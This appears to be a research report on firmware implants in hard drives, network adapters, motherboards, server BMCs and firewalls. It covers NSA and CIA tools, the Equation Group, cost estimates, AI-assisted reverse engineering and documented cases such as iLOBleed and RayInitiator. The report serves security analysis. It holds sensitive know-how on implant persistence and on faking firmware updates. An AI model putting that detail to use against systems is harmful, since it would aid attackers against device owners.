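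The clearest account is in an internal NSA article from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. According to the manager who wrote it, staff intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment and took them to a secret location, where TAO employees installed "beacon" implants that would later contact the agency over the internet. Staff then repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit. A photograph shows staff opening a box marked with Cisco's name.

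The manager called these operations some of TAO's most productive, and described one implant that made contact after several months and gave the agency a way into the target's network. This account is better evidence of use than a catalogue entry because it includes a result. The article does not specify whether the beacons were in firmware, in ordinary software or on extra chips, so it does not confirm that the NSA used IRATEMONK or any other particular product this way.

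Interdiction did not always require an expert. The NSA noted that a non-technical operator could install DEITYBOUNCE from a USB stick. The obstacle was identifying and intercepting the right shipment. The same difficulty would limit interdiction of AI servers, although a large order of accelerators is easier to identify than a single laptop.

### The internship page

The NSA's *S3285/InternProjects* (2015), an internal wiki page of project ideas for interns in its Persistence Division, includes plans for IRATEMONK. Der Spiegel published it on 17 January 2015. One idea was a "covert storage product" for a hard drive. The altered firmware would report, say, only half of the drive's capacity, and the operating system could not reach the rest. A special command would make the hidden half appear as a second partition the next time the drive started, and another command would hide it again.

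People often date this page to 2006 and read it as an early sketch of what Kaspersky found. The Snowden Archive, an online collection of leaked documents, lists it as NSA's *InternProjects* (2015) and gives a creation date of 11 January 2006. A reader commenting on Kaspersky's 2015 announcement also used the 2006 date to argue that the agency had taken eight years to finish the product.

The leaked version of the page must be later than that date, because its classification notice cites a manual from January 2007. One project had a prototype for Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009. According to another entry, a new file system was expected to become the default in version 17 or 18 of Fedora, a Linux system whose version 17 came out in 2012. The leaked version therefore probably dates from about 2011, some three years after the catalogue. The mistaken date may come from the classification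 notice, which also cites a guide from 11 July 2006.

The June 2010 version of the Equation Group's module already had its hidden store, so the page, which has a later date, is not evidence of an early intention that led to it. The module's store was in the System Area, not in a hidden half of the drive. The interns' covert storage was a separate idea, and there is no public evidence that anyone built it.

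The page is more informative about IRATEMONK itself, because it names the parts that a new drive family required:

- a firmware implant for the drive's own processor;
- matching start-up code, called IMBIOS, for the computer's main processor;
- support in WICKEDVICAR, the tool that surveyed a target remotely and installed the implant;
- an entry in a database of firmware and implants.

IMBIOS loaded another program, SIERRAMIST, and a separate technique then started the agency's malware inside Windows. This fits trulycrisp's reconstruction of the Equation Group's module, in which operators examined a drive and then sent firmware prepared for it.

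The division wanted interns to extend IRATEMONK to solid-state drives, the newest Seagate drives, drives from Hitachi and Fujitsu, and more Samsung models. It also wanted to know whether IRATEMONK could work on servers with RAID, where a drive implant would offer more hidden storage than a BIOS implant. So around 2011 the agency still lacked a drive implant for such servers. The division also counted self-encrypting drives among its more difficult problems. Their security measures "often thwart" attempts to change the firmware, the author wrote.

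Some of the projects were for sabotage. A team called POLITERAIN looked for ways to damage computers remotely through their hardware. It had found a method that might permanently disable network cards, and wanted an intern to turn it into a usable tool. Other projects would erase hard drives or the BIOS of a brand of server that many rival governments used. The division also had a BIOS backdoor, BERSERKR, that controlled the computer's network card with its own driver, so it could communicate without the operating system. It did not change the card's firmware, and these documents do not describe an implant hidden inside a network card.

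### The CIA's Sonic Screwdriver

The CIA put attack code into the firmware of a network adapter. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published CIA documents on Apple computers under the title *Dark Matter*, including the manual for Sonic Screwdriver, an Apple Thunderbolt-to-Ethernet adapter with modified firmware. An operator plugged the adapter into a Mac and switched the computer on. As it started, the Mac ran code from the adapter that let the operator boot it from a USB stick or other device, even if the owner had set a firmware password to prevent this. The operator could then install other malware.

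The adapter used the same start-up mechanism that Regenscheid described for NICs and GPUs. Thunderbolt extends PCI Express, the internal connection that servers use for these cards. Sonic Screwdriver is therefore direct evidence that a state agency had developed this method for a network device.

An operator had to carry Sonic Screwdriver to the target computer and took it away afterwards, whereas IRATEMONK stayed in the victim's own drive. Sonic Screwdriver gave the CIA access to the computer but did not itself persist there, and it did not intercept network traffic. Apple said in 2017 that it had already fixed the Mac flaws in the documents on all models launched after 2013.

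### Was the Equation Group the NSA?

Kaspersky did not name a country when it announced the Equation Group. A day later, Sean (2015), writing for the Finnish security company F-Secure, linked the group to the NSA in *The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK*. He argued that the group had exactly the abilities listed in the ANT catalogue, since its malware could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from the same manufacturers.

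The details match more closely than his short post suggests. In 2008 IRATEMONK supported drives from four makers, and version 3.0.1 of the Equation Group's module, from 2010, supported the same four. The internship page of about 2011 proposes adding Hitachi and solid-state drives, and version 4.2.0, from 2013, supported both. Fujitsu is not on Kaspersky's list, but Toshiba is, and Toshiba had bought Fujitsu's hard-drive business in 2009. Any attacker would want to cover the largest makers, so the first match alone would prove little. The module's later additions are harder to explain that way because they match what the NSA had planned.

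The codenames also suggest a link to the NSA. Kaspersky found the names STRAITACID and STRAITSHOOTER, which resemble the NSA's STRAITBIZARRE, in the group's malware. It also found the abbreviation UR. This very probably stood for the UNITEDRAKE platform, since the internship page refers to making a tool into a "UR plug-in" and the catalogue describes plug-ins for UNITEDRAKE. Kaspersky's list includes a keystroke recorder called GROK, and The Intercept, a US news site, had reported in March 2014 that the NSA had one of that name.

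Another attacker could have inserted these names to mislead investigators, but only if it already knew them. Kaspersky's products blocked one of the group's tools, the Fanny worm, in December 2008, five years before the catalogue became public. Fanny also used two previously unknown flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, which journalists have widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The link to Stuxnet is weaker evidence, because allied agencies might share their discoveries.

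In a Reuters report reprinted in ExposeFacts' *Russian researchers expose breakthrough U.S. spying program*, an anonymous former NSA employee said that Kaspersky's analysis was correct. A second anonymous source, a former intelligence operative, confirmed that the NSA had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but did not know which operations had used it. Kaspersky's researchers later linked the tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2016 to the Equation Group, because the tools and the group's malware contained the same unusual encryption code.

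This evidence makes it very likely that the Equation Group was the NSA or worked for it. The file nls_933w.dll was probably part of the IRATEMONK project, though this is less certain. No one has published a file that the NSA labelled IRATEMONK, and investigators never recovered the firmware that would carry out the boot-record substitution described in the catalogue. The US government has not confirmed either connection.

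### The manufacturers' denials

The companies denied helping the NSA. Western Digital told The Register in 2013 that it had no knowledge of government implants on its drives and had not helped develop them. Dell said it did not work with any government to weaken its products, and Apple made a similar statement about its own.

In 2015, the question came up again of how the Equation Group had learned enough about so many drives to rewrite their firmware. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky said in iTnews' *NSA hiding spyware in hard drives* that there was "zero chance" that someone could rewrite a drive's operating system using public information. That raised the suspicion that the NSA had obtained the makers' source code, the human-readable form of their firmware. Western Digital said it had not given its source code to government agencies. Micron said it knew of no foreign code in its products, and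 Seagate said it had secure measures against tampering and reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). The other drive makers would not tell Reuters whether they had shared source code with the NSA.

These statements are about what the companies did or knew, so they could all be true even if IRATEMONK worked exactly as the catalogue describes. The NSA could have stolen source code or managed without it, as Zaddach and colleagues did with their commercial drive. The NSA internship page describes support for the newest Seagate drives as "primarily" a reverse-engineering effort, and work on solid-state drives also involved reverse engineering. So by then, at least, the agency expected to attack some new drives without the makers' help.

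## How much skill and money does a device-firmware implant take?

A few skilled people can put malicious code into one model of hard drive in less than a year. Academic researchers did it in 2013 with about ten person-months of work, and hobbyists have since done part of the same work in weeks. A reliable tool for six drive families, like the Equation Group's 2010 module, would have cost much more, probably several million dollars. Reverse engineering may be getting cheaper, because in 2026 AI models did most of that work on some simple devices.

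### Ten person-months for one drive

Zaddach and colleagues provide the best public measure of the effort involved, reporting that their work took "roughly ten man-months". Their paper has eight authors, most of them from universities and an IBM laboratory. They relied on public information and reverse engineering, without help from the drive's manufacturer.

The researchers chose an ordinary commercial drive with an ARM processor, a common type in small devices. A second drive from the same product family had almost the same internal design, and a brief look at one from another major maker showed a similar design. Some of what they learned from the first drive would therefore have applied to the others.

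Most of the difficulty was in working out what the firmware did. The manufacturer's update files were in an undocumented format, so the researchers first used a diagnostic menu to copy the firmware from the running drive's memory. The processor had no hardware support for debugging (pausing a program to inspect it), so they wrote a small debugger and placed it in the drive's memory. The firmware sometimes overwrote this debugger when it loaded new code, so they had to find and adapt every routine that loaded code. They also built a rig that automatically switched the drive's power off and on, because a failed experiment could leave the drive unresponsive.

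The researchers inserted the backdoor between the drive's cache and its disk. The drive stores incoming data in the cache, confirms to the computer that it has received the data, and writes them to the disk later. The computer was therefore no longer waiting when the backdoor searched each block for hidden requests, which made the delay hard to notice. Over 30 runs on a desktop computer, the backdoor slowed writing by less than 1 per cent. With the operating system's usual file cache switched on, the researchers could not measure any difference.

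The real drive became unstable when the implant read several blocks in a row, and the team did not fix the fault because it only wanted to show that the attack was feasible. The researchers said the drive could still carry out a simpler attack, recognising the computer's login program as the computer saved it to disk and storing a version with a backdoor instead. On the emulated drive they used for the forum attack, they could read 74 kilobytes per second, so a gigabyte would take nearly four hours.

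Zaddach and colleagues concluded that "moderately funded criminals, botnet herders and academic researchers" could build a hard-drive firmware backdoor. Their own work supports this, but only for a prototype on one drive.

### What other researchers achieved

Jeroen Domburg, a hardware hacker also known as Sprite_TM, independently modified a drive from a different manufacturer and presented his work in the Netherlands in 2013. According to Hackaday's *[Sprite_TM] OHM2013 Talk* (2013), he had no datasheets for the controller and started from a forum post that showed the layout of its debugging connection. He demonstrated the modified drive on a web server he had already broken into, using it to set a login password remotely, according to iTnews' *Hardware hack grants remote persistent password bypassing*. Zaddach and colleagues saw his success as confirming that moderately funded attackers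 could reverse engineer a hard drive's firmware.

Two years later a malware researcher tried the same thing as a hobby. According to MalwareTech's *Hard Disk Firmware Hacking (Part 1)* (2015), he had looked into hard-drive and GPU firmware a couple of years earlier but had known too little about reverse engineering to get far. He began publishing the new attempt in April 2015. In May, MalwareTech's *Hard Disk Firmware Hacking (Part 5)* (2015) announced that he could inject code into the drive's firmware, both from a program on the connected computer and with physical access to the drive. This met the requirement to write to the device, but he had no useful implant because he had not yet decided what the code should do.

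USB sticks were easier to reprogram. In 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of the security company SRLabs demonstrated BadUSB, an attack that reprograms the controller chip in a USB device so that it behaves like a different kind of device. Nohl told SecurityWeek that SRLabs had spent three months on two chips, whereas Dark Reading's *When Good USB Devices Go Bad* reported less than two months. SRLabs said that very common controller chips had no protection against reprogramming. Several companies used the same chips in their sticks, so work on one chip applied to many products.

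Two other researchers, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson, then repeated the attack and published their code. Caudill, quoted in Help Net Security's *Researchers release BadUSB attack code*, argued that manufacturers would never fix a weakness that only attackers with large budgets could exploit. The replication made it hard to claim that BadUSB needed such a budget.

Two academics, Meijer and van Gastel, also reverse engineered the firmware of solid-state drives for *Self-encrypting deception* (2019). They studied drives from three manufacturers, which together made about 60 per cent of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They were looking for faults in the drives' built-in encryption, and on many models they could recover all the data without a password. Many of the drives had a debugging connection exposed on the circuit board. Their work is useful evidence that a small team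 can understand firmware from several makers, but it is weaker evidence about remote implants, because they assumed an attacker with physical access to the drive.

Public work on NIC firmware is older than these drive projects. In 2008 Arrigo Triulzi presented a network card backdoor that, according to Zaddach and colleagues, gave the attacker a command shell running on the computer's GPU. Most hardware backdoors of that period used the device only as a starting point for infecting the operating system, which exposed them to security software. Triulzi showed that an attacker could keep operating inside the peripherals instead.

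The most recent drive project is by Ryan Miceli, who runs the blog I Code 4 Coffee. Miceli (2026), in *HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1*, describes his attempt to make a drive respond slowly when an Xbox 360 read a particular sector, because he thought the delay would help him exploit a flaw in the console. He started with three hard drives and a solid-state drive. Much of the information he found online was more than 15 years old and was either wrong or did not apply to his models.

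He obtained firmware for three of the four drives, but could not identify one drive's processor type. He concentrated on a Western Digital drive and eventually found the code that handled reads. His patch added a delay of about 450 milliseconds, more than twice what he had intended. He only ever ran it in the drive's working memory, so switching off the power removed it. In the end, the console exploit worked without the patch.

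Miceli mentions working 20 hours a day for seven days, or about 140 hours, but does not make clear how much of that time he spent on the drive. His patch did one thing on one drive and had no persistence, which is much less than the Zaddach team achieved in ten person-months.

### Why a dependable tool costs more than a prototype

A researcher can fail many times and keep working. Miceli planned to add a separate flash chip to his drive because he expected his first patches to fail and feared that he could otherwise ruin a dozen drives before making progress. An operator who rewrites the firmware of a drive in another country has nobody there to replace a chip or switch the power off and on. If the installation fails, the operator may lose both access to the computer and the secrecy of the operation.

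A tool also has to cope with conditions that a prototype can ignore. Drives of the same model may have different firmware versions, wear and faults. The implant must keep working through power cuts, heavy use and months of continuous operation without corrupting the owner's files. Developers have to test all this on a stock of drives and repeat the tests after each fix. A spy agency might therefore have needed longer to remove the instability that Zaddach and colleagues left in their prototype than to write the rest of the implant.

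Besides the implant itself, an operator needs software that can recognise the drive, save the original firmware, install the modified version and later remove it. The Equation Group's module did most of this. The group also needed start-up code for Windows and a way to keep its installer working on different computers.

The tool needs maintenance after it is built, because manufacturers release new drives and change their firmware. Without updates, it covers fewer targets each year. According to slides from the International Cryptographic Module Conference (2015), drive implants were not yet a large threat to consumers because each replacement firmware was specific to its vendor, infecting each drive was expensive, and reverse engineering the vendor-specific commands took a lot of time.

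### How the developers learned undocumented functions

The Equation Group's module used factory functions that the drive makers had never published. Its developers could have learned about them in at least four ways, and the evidence for each differs.

An attacker who has a drive's firmware can reverse engineer it to learn which commands the drive accepts. Miceli found a table of 67 vendor-specific commands in the firmware of his Western Digital drive. The NSA's internship page describes reverse engineering as the main task in supporting the newest Seagate drives, which suggests that the agency did not have the source code for those models.

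A leaked internal Western Digital manual, now public, covers most of the commands that the module uses on the company's drives. The manual is four years older than the module, but no one has shown that the Equation Group had a copy. It also cannot have been the group's only source, because it omits a command that reads the controller's memory, and trulycrisp could not find that command documented anywhere online.

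Companies that recover data from broken drives need many of the same functions as an attacker. PC-3000, a professional recovery tool, uses vendor-specific commands to repair drives and copy their firmware. Its users have uploaded firmware copies to public forums, which is where Miceli got his Western Digital firmware. The tool's manual also documents many of the firmware sections that the Equation Group's module read. An agency could have bought such a tool and studied it, although there is no direct evidence that the NSA did.

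Costin Raiu of Kaspersky thought that public information could not have been enough to build the module, which led to the suspicion that the NSA had the manufacturers' source code. trulycrisp argues only that the developers probably had at least some of the manufacturers' internal documents, because the module uses so many obscure functions on so many kinds of drive.

Some of this information was available legally. According to MalwareTech's *Hard Disk Firmware Hacking (Part 2)* (2015), people could get details of the Marvell chips that control many drives by signing a non-disclosure agreement and probably paying a fee. An intelligence agency could do that through a front company.

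Raiu's claim is too strong if it means that no outsider could rewrite a drive's firmware. The Zaddach team had done so two years earlier, using public information and reverse engineering. The number of drives is a better argument for inside help. The same developers supported six drive families by 2010 and twelve by 2013, and source code would have saved them a great deal of time on each.

The developers most likely combined internal documents, knowledge from the data-recovery trade, and reverse engineering to fill the gaps. What appear to be the NSA's own records support only the reverse engineering. The case for stolen or shared source code rests on inference, and the developers could have built the module without it.

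### An estimate for six drive families

At the Zaddach team's ten person-months each, six unstable prototypes would take 60 person-months, or five years of work for one person. The table adds allowances for making them reliable and for maintaining them over three years, roughly the gap between the dates of the module's two known versions. All the inputs except the ten person-months are assumptions.

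| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for one family (person-months) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Prototypes for six families | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Allowance for reliability | 15 | 60 | 180 |
| Upkeep for three years | 18 | 72 | 144 |
| **Total person-months** | **63** | **192** | **414** |
| Cost of one specialist for a year | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| **Total cost** | **about $1 million** | **about $5 million** | **about $14 million** |

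The low case assumes that the developers reused much of their work. Two of the six families were from Seagate and two from Western Digital, and Zaddach and colleagues expected that moving between models from the same maker would be fairly easy. Vendor documents would also have saved time. The high case assumes that some drives were harder to work on than the one in the 2013 study.

The allowance for reliability is the least certain figure. It adds half as much work as the prototypes in the low case, the same amount in the middle case and twice as much in the high case. The assumed upkeep staff is one half-time person in the low case, two full-time people in the middle case and four in the high case. The cost of a specialist includes salary and overheads.

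The middle case fits the little that outsiders have inferred about the module's history. trulycrisp judged from the tool's maturity that it had probably been in development for at least several years before June 2010. In the middle case, building six reliable implants takes 120 person-months, or two and a half years for a team of four. Kaspersky's estimate of millions in investment also falls within the range, but this is only mild support because Kaspersky was judging from outside too.

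These totals exclude the cost of first breaking into the computer, the rest of the group's malware, the operators who guided each installation, and the six further families that version 4.2.0 supported. The NSA's catalogue price of $0 for IRATEMONK can't be used to estimate any of these costs, because it probably meant only that another copy cost nothing to supply.

For a state, even $14 million is a modest sum. The supply of skilled people may limit it more, since the same specialists could be finding flaws in operating systems or firewalls instead. The cost per victim can also be high. An agency that spent $5 million on an implant and used it on ten computers would have paid $500,000 per computer, not counting the operators' time.

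### What AI assistance changes

Miceli did all his published drive work without AI, so his first article is evidence of what a person can do unaided. He later used AI on the other drives, including the one whose processor he could not identify, and gave Anthropic's Claude access to debug a hard drive, but he left those results for a second article. In the first article, he also predicts that keeping firmware research secret will do little to stop criminals once they can use AI for the analysis.

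The most detailed figures on AI assistance come from *Everything I own, owned* by Chaz Schlarp, whom TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* identifies as a senior security engineer at Amazon. Schlarp describes giving Claude Opus 5 the firmware and update software for five devices on or near his desk. He asked it to work out the update process, write a new update tool and look for hidden functions. The model worked for about 13 hours in total over two weeks of evenings, and Schlarp typed 98 prompts.

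| Device | AI working time (hours) | Prompts | Protection of firmware | Modified firmware installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | 3.7 | 33 | Checksum only | Yes; the recording light stays off |
| ASUS monitor | 1.2 | 13 | Checksum only | No |
| Shure microphone | 4.2 | 32 | No real protection | None reported |
| Elgato video capture device | 1.5 | 10 | None | None reported |
| Elgato desk light | 2.4 | 10 | Signature, checked only during an update | Yes; the device has a new name |

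The desk light is the most relevant case, because its maker signs the firmware. The model found a flaw that let anyone on the same Wi-Fi network disable the signature check, and Schlarp then installed altered firmware. In 2013, Zaddach and colleagues had warned about this weakness in signed updates.

Schlarp concluded that people should now assume any device attached to a computer could contain an implant. In his view, malicious firmware used to require a large investment for each device model, and an AI agent now does that work. His results support this for firmware analysis, but he installed modified firmware on only two of the five devices, and neither change was a hidden implant that had to run for months. He did not modify his monitor because it was expensive.

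In another 2026 case, the owner of a second-hand HP laptop used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help defeat the signature check in its BIOS and reveal 55 hidden settings. TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* notes that the technique was already well known and that the AI did not act alone. The modification applied to one model and one firmware version, and required physical access. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code entra nel BIOS HP* reports about 18 attempts at writing the firmware before one worked. The owner could recover from each failure with an external hardware programmer, but a remote attacker might get only one attempt.

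In another project, the hardware hacker Aaron Christophel got the game Doom running on the small screen of a USB stick. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker gets Doom running on a USB flash drive's built-in LCD* credits AI with most of the reverse engineering and programming, and quotes Christophel as saying that he could not have done it himself in a few hours. He reprogrammed the chip that controls the screen, not the separate chip that manages the stored data, so the project is not a storage implant.

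AI has also decoded the signals between devices and computers, a different task from understanding firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast reverse engineers world's smallest HDD to access data* describes an AI agent that interpreted recorded signals from an obsolete Toshiba drive and wrote software to read the disk. Phoronix's *Claude Code / AI Shows Potential For Reverse-Engineering Hardware For Linux Support* reports that Christian Schaller of Red Hat got a film scanner working on Linux in much the same way. This method reveals only the commands used during the recording. Factory commands rarely appear in normal traffic, so an attacker would still need the firmware, a manual or a maker's repair tool.

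Schlarp and Christophel were experienced before they used AI, and the laptop's owner needed to know a fair amount about BIOS firmware. The cases show experts working much faster with AI, but they don't show that a beginner could build a drive implant.

AI may lower the cost of a dependable tool by less than these cases suggest. If it removed nine-tenths of the prototype work in the middle estimate and changed nothing else, the total would fall by only 28 per cent, from 192 to 138 person-months, because most of the remaining labour is testing and upkeep. AI could reduce that part too. Schlarp left the model working on the video capture device overnight and found a working update tool in the morning, and an agency could run similar sessions on many drives.

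Faster analysis would change which products are worth attacking. A team that must spend ten person-months on each drive has reason to concentrate on the best-selling families, but if AI cuts the analysis to days, the same team can consider a device that only a few organisations own. It would still need units to test and possibly break, which was a trivial expense for hard drives but could be a large part of the budget for data-centre GPUs.

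## How often have firmware implants been found in use?

Investigators have publicly documented only a few firmware implants on victims' machines since Kaspersky reported on the Equation Group in 2015. Most were in motherboards, and the rest were in hard drives, a server's BMC and firewalls. When investigators reported how many machines had altered firmware, the number was very small. Few organisations inspect firmware, so the real total must be higher, but investigators found several of these implants without any routine firmware check.

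### The documented cases

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes the first implant found in the motherboard firmware of a victim's computer. Kaspersky later reported three more, the first in *MosaicRegressor* (2020). In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz announced iLOBleed. The company's *What is iLO?* describes it as the first malware found in the firmware of HP's server controllers. The most recent case is RayInitiator, found in Cisco firewalls. The main accounts are *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and a notice from Cisco (2025).

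| Reported | Implant | Component | Discoverer | Suspected actor | Known victims | How investigators noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Equation Group module | Hard drives | Kaspersky | Very likely the NSA | "A few" | Installer files on infected computers; no one recovered the firmware |
| September 2018 | LoJax | Motherboard | ESET | Sednit, also called APT28 (Russia) | A few government organisations targeted; altered firmware on at least one computer | Firmware-writing tools alongside the group's other malware |
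| October 2020 | MosaicRegressor | Motherboard | Kaspersky | Unknown; possibly Chinese-speaking | Altered firmware on two computers | Firmware scanner |
| December 2021 | iLOBleed | HP server BMC | Amnpardaz | Unknown | Organisations in Iran; number not published | Investigation of attacks on servers; mismatched login page |
| January 2022 | MoonBounce | Motherboard | Kaspersky | APT41 (China) | One computer | Firmware scanner |
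| July 2022 | CosmicStrand | Motherboard | Kaspersky; Qihoo 360 found an earlier version in 2017 | Unknown; Chinese-speaking | Individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia; number not published | Security software on victims' computers |
| September 2025 | RayInitiator | Cisco firewalls | Cisco with US and UK agencies | The state-sponsored group behind the ArcaneDoor campaign | Number not published | Analysis of network traffic and of firmware taken from firewalls |

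The list is incomplete and leaves out, for example, altered operating system images on routers and malware that replaces start-up files on an ordinary disk, where a wipe would remove it. RayInitiator is a borderline case because a firewall's start-up code runs on its main processor, as the BIOS does in a server. It is on the list because it is stored apart from the operating system and survives upgrades.

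### Implants in motherboard firmware

Modern computers start from firmware called UEFI, which succeeded the original BIOS and is stored on a flash chip on the motherboard. An implant there can survive even when the hard drive is replaced.

According to ESET (2018), the Sednit group, which has operated since at least 2004, used components of the LoJax malware against government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. Only some of those components accessed the firmware, so more organisations received LoJax malware than had confirmed firmware infections.

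MosaicRegressor shows the same gap more clearly. According to Kaspersky, the wider malware spied on diplomats and members of a non-governmental organisation, all with ties to North Korea. Threatpost's *Rare Bootkit Malware Targets North Korea-Linked Diplomats* reports that several dozen victims received some part of it, but Kaspersky found altered firmware on only two computers. The attackers reached most victims by much simpler means, such as emails with malicious attachments.

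The attackers had adapted firmware code leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Kaspersky couldn't establish how they had written the code to the motherboards. Someone with access to the computer may have started it from a specially prepared USB stick, a possibility described in VSDaily's *Control, Alt, Can't Delete*. Threatpost reported signs that a Chinese-speaking group was responsible, while Computer Weekly noted that no one could confidently link the campaign to a known group.

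Kaspersky found MoonBounce on a single computer and attributed it to APT41, a Chinese espionage group. CosmicStrand's victims seem to have been private individuals using the free version of Kaspersky's software, and Kaspersky found no link between them and any organisation. The infected computers had Gigabyte or ASUS motherboards of an older design. Kaspersky never learned how the implant got onto them, so it could not tell whether the attackers had chosen these people or the infected motherboards had reached them by chance.

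In at least two of these campaigns, the attackers altered the firmware of only a small share of the computers they infected, and the Equation Group used its hard-drive module just as sparingly. These small shares are stronger evidence of selective use than the low totals alone, because investigators had already found the other victims and could compare the two groups. The evidence is still imperfect because investigators can often identify ordinary malware on a computer without being able to examine its firmware, so they may have missed some implants.

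### iLOBleed

The iLOBleed case is the closest in the table to an attack on an AI cluster, because it involved the BMC, which almost every data-centre server has. HP calls its version Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO.

Amnpardaz investigated several incidents from 2020 onwards in which an attacker had hidden an implant in the iLO firmware. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that the implant was disguised as one of the firmware's own modules. It gave the attacker full control of the server, but Amnpardaz saw it used only to erase the server's disks. The attacker had set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so the disks could be erased again after an administrator reinstalled the operating system.

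To prevent its removal, the implant also blocked iLO firmware updates. It showed administrators a false progress display and then reported the new version number. Kaspersky had warned of the same problem with hard drives.

The deception was visible because HP had redesigned the iLO login page between versions and the implant did not copy the new design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screenshot in which an infected controller displays the version number 2.55 but still has the login page of version 2.30. An administrator who knew both designs could therefore spot the infection without special equipment, though a more careful attacker would have copied the new page.

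No one has established how the attacker installed iLOBleed. SecurityWeek noted that the malware appeared to use known flaws in the iLO firmware. The attacker could have reached the controller over the network, or from the server's operating system after breaking into that first. HPE (2022), which now makes these servers, said it had patched the relevant flaw in 2017. If the attacker used that flaw, the victims had gone years without installing the update.

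HPE and Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, gave different accounts of which servers were vulnerable. HPE said the flaw affected iLO 4 but not iLO 2, 3 or 5. Eclypsium thought earlier models might also be at risk because they lacked a hardware root of trust. It added that iLO 5, which has one, could still be at risk if rolled back to a vulnerable version. The accounts are partly compatible, since HPE was describing one flaw and Eclypsium was considering other ways to install an implant.

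Amnpardaz thought that only a well-funded group could have afforded this attack, and called it a "blatant mistake" to use such a tool for wiping disks, which makes discovery more likely. This matters for estimating how many implants remain hidden, because an attacker who had used the same implant only to watch the server would have given the owner much less reason to investigate.

### CVE-2024-54085

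In the second server case, attackers exploited a BMC flaw, but there is no public evidence that they installed an implant. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. It lets an attacker bypass the BMC's login over the network and has the maximum severity score of 10.

On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw to its catalogue of flaws that it has evidence of attackers using. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), it was reportedly the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The entry does not identify the attackers or their victims.

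According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference presentation on BMC security, an attacker who gets past the login can control the server's keyboard and screen, its power, the disk it starts from and its firmware updates. The attacker could try to install an implant through a firmware update, but could also start the server from another disk and copy its files, or switch it off. Exploitation alone therefore doesn't show that an attacker installed an implant, and an investigator would need to recover altered firmware to confirm it.

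Moore distinguishes implants from exploited flaws in his timeline of BMC attacks. He lists iLOBleed as a resident implant in 2021 and CVE-2024-54085 as an exploited flaw in 2025. Other entries are also attacks without an implant, such as the JungleSec ransomware of 2018, whose operators got into machines through server management controllers. Eclypsium's survey of iLO controllers found 7,799 that anyone could reach from the internet, 44 of which displayed signs of ransomware on their login pages. A ransom note there is evidence of a break-in but not necessarily of an implant, because an attacker may need only an administrator's password to post it.

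Opportunities for such attacks are common, but Moore's timeline includes only one recovered implant. His 2026 scan found 83,659 apparent BMCs on the public internet, excluding nearly 28,000 probable decoys. Of the 40,634 machines that answered a standard management protocol, 59 per cent would give anyone a scrambled copy of a password, which an attacker could then try to crack. He also used AI models to examine BMC firmware from 40 vendors and reported 123 confirmed findings.

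Whether an AI server has this flaw depends on the server model. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes MegaRAC as common in data centres and "likely" present in AI infrastructure, but doesn't identify an affected AI cluster. NVIDIA's firmware guide for its DGX B200 server refers to OpenBMC, a different BMC program. The CISA entry contains no evidence that the attackers were interested in AI.

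### RayInitiator and its successor

In May 2025 several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco assigned a full-time team, which gave affected customers software with extra detection, studied recorded network traffic and extracted firmware from infected firewalls. The attackers had made the investigation difficult by switching off logs and deliberately crashing firewalls before anyone could examine them.

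The attackers had broken in through flaws that Cisco did not yet know about. On some of the firewalls, they also altered the start-up firmware to install RayInitiator. Each time the firewall started, RayInitiator placed a small piece of code in the running firewall software, and that code waited for a web request with markings specific to that victim. The attackers used such requests to load a second program, LINE VIPER, into memory. The NCSC found that LINE VIPER could record traffic while hiding the recording from the administrator's list. It could also copy administrators' commands, suppress selected log messages and let the attackers' devices bypass the login for remote users.

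The firmware implant, RayInitiator, did little except restore access, while a separate program, LINE VIPER, did the spying. LINE VIPER disappeared when the firewall restarted, but RayInitiator let the attackers load it again. Antiy had proposed that the Equation Group divided the work in the same way.

Cisco saw altered firmware only on models without Secure Boot, its system for checking signatures on start-up code. The NCSC dates these models to 2012, and Cisco announced their end of life in 2020. Decipher's *Cisco Warns of Attacks on Two ASA Flaws* (2025) quotes CISA as saying the group had been able to alter this firmware since at least 2024. The group could therefore have been altering it for a year or more before the public found out.

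In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the NCSC announced another implant, FIRESTARTER, on newer Cisco firewalls. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, attributed it to the same attackers. CyberScoop reports that CISA found it on a federal agency's firewall after noticing suspicious network connections. Paganini (2026) reports that the attackers had infected that firewall in September 2025 and that the implant survived later security patches.

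FIRESTARTER does not meet the table's definition of a firmware implant. It copies itself into the operating system's start-up sequence when the firewall shuts down normally, then removes the traces after the restart. Pulling out the power cord prevents it from making the copy. Cisco (2026) warned that the ordinary restart commands would not remove it and recommended reinstalling all of the firewall's software.

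Cisco's 2025 notice reported no successful compromise of any model with Secure Boot. The later discovery showed that the attackers were already inside one such model, the federal agency's firewall, in September 2025. Cisco had rightly said only that it had not observed a compromise. Its narrower finding, that the attackers had not altered the start-up firmware of these models, still fits the evidence from 2026.

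### The Supermicro dispute

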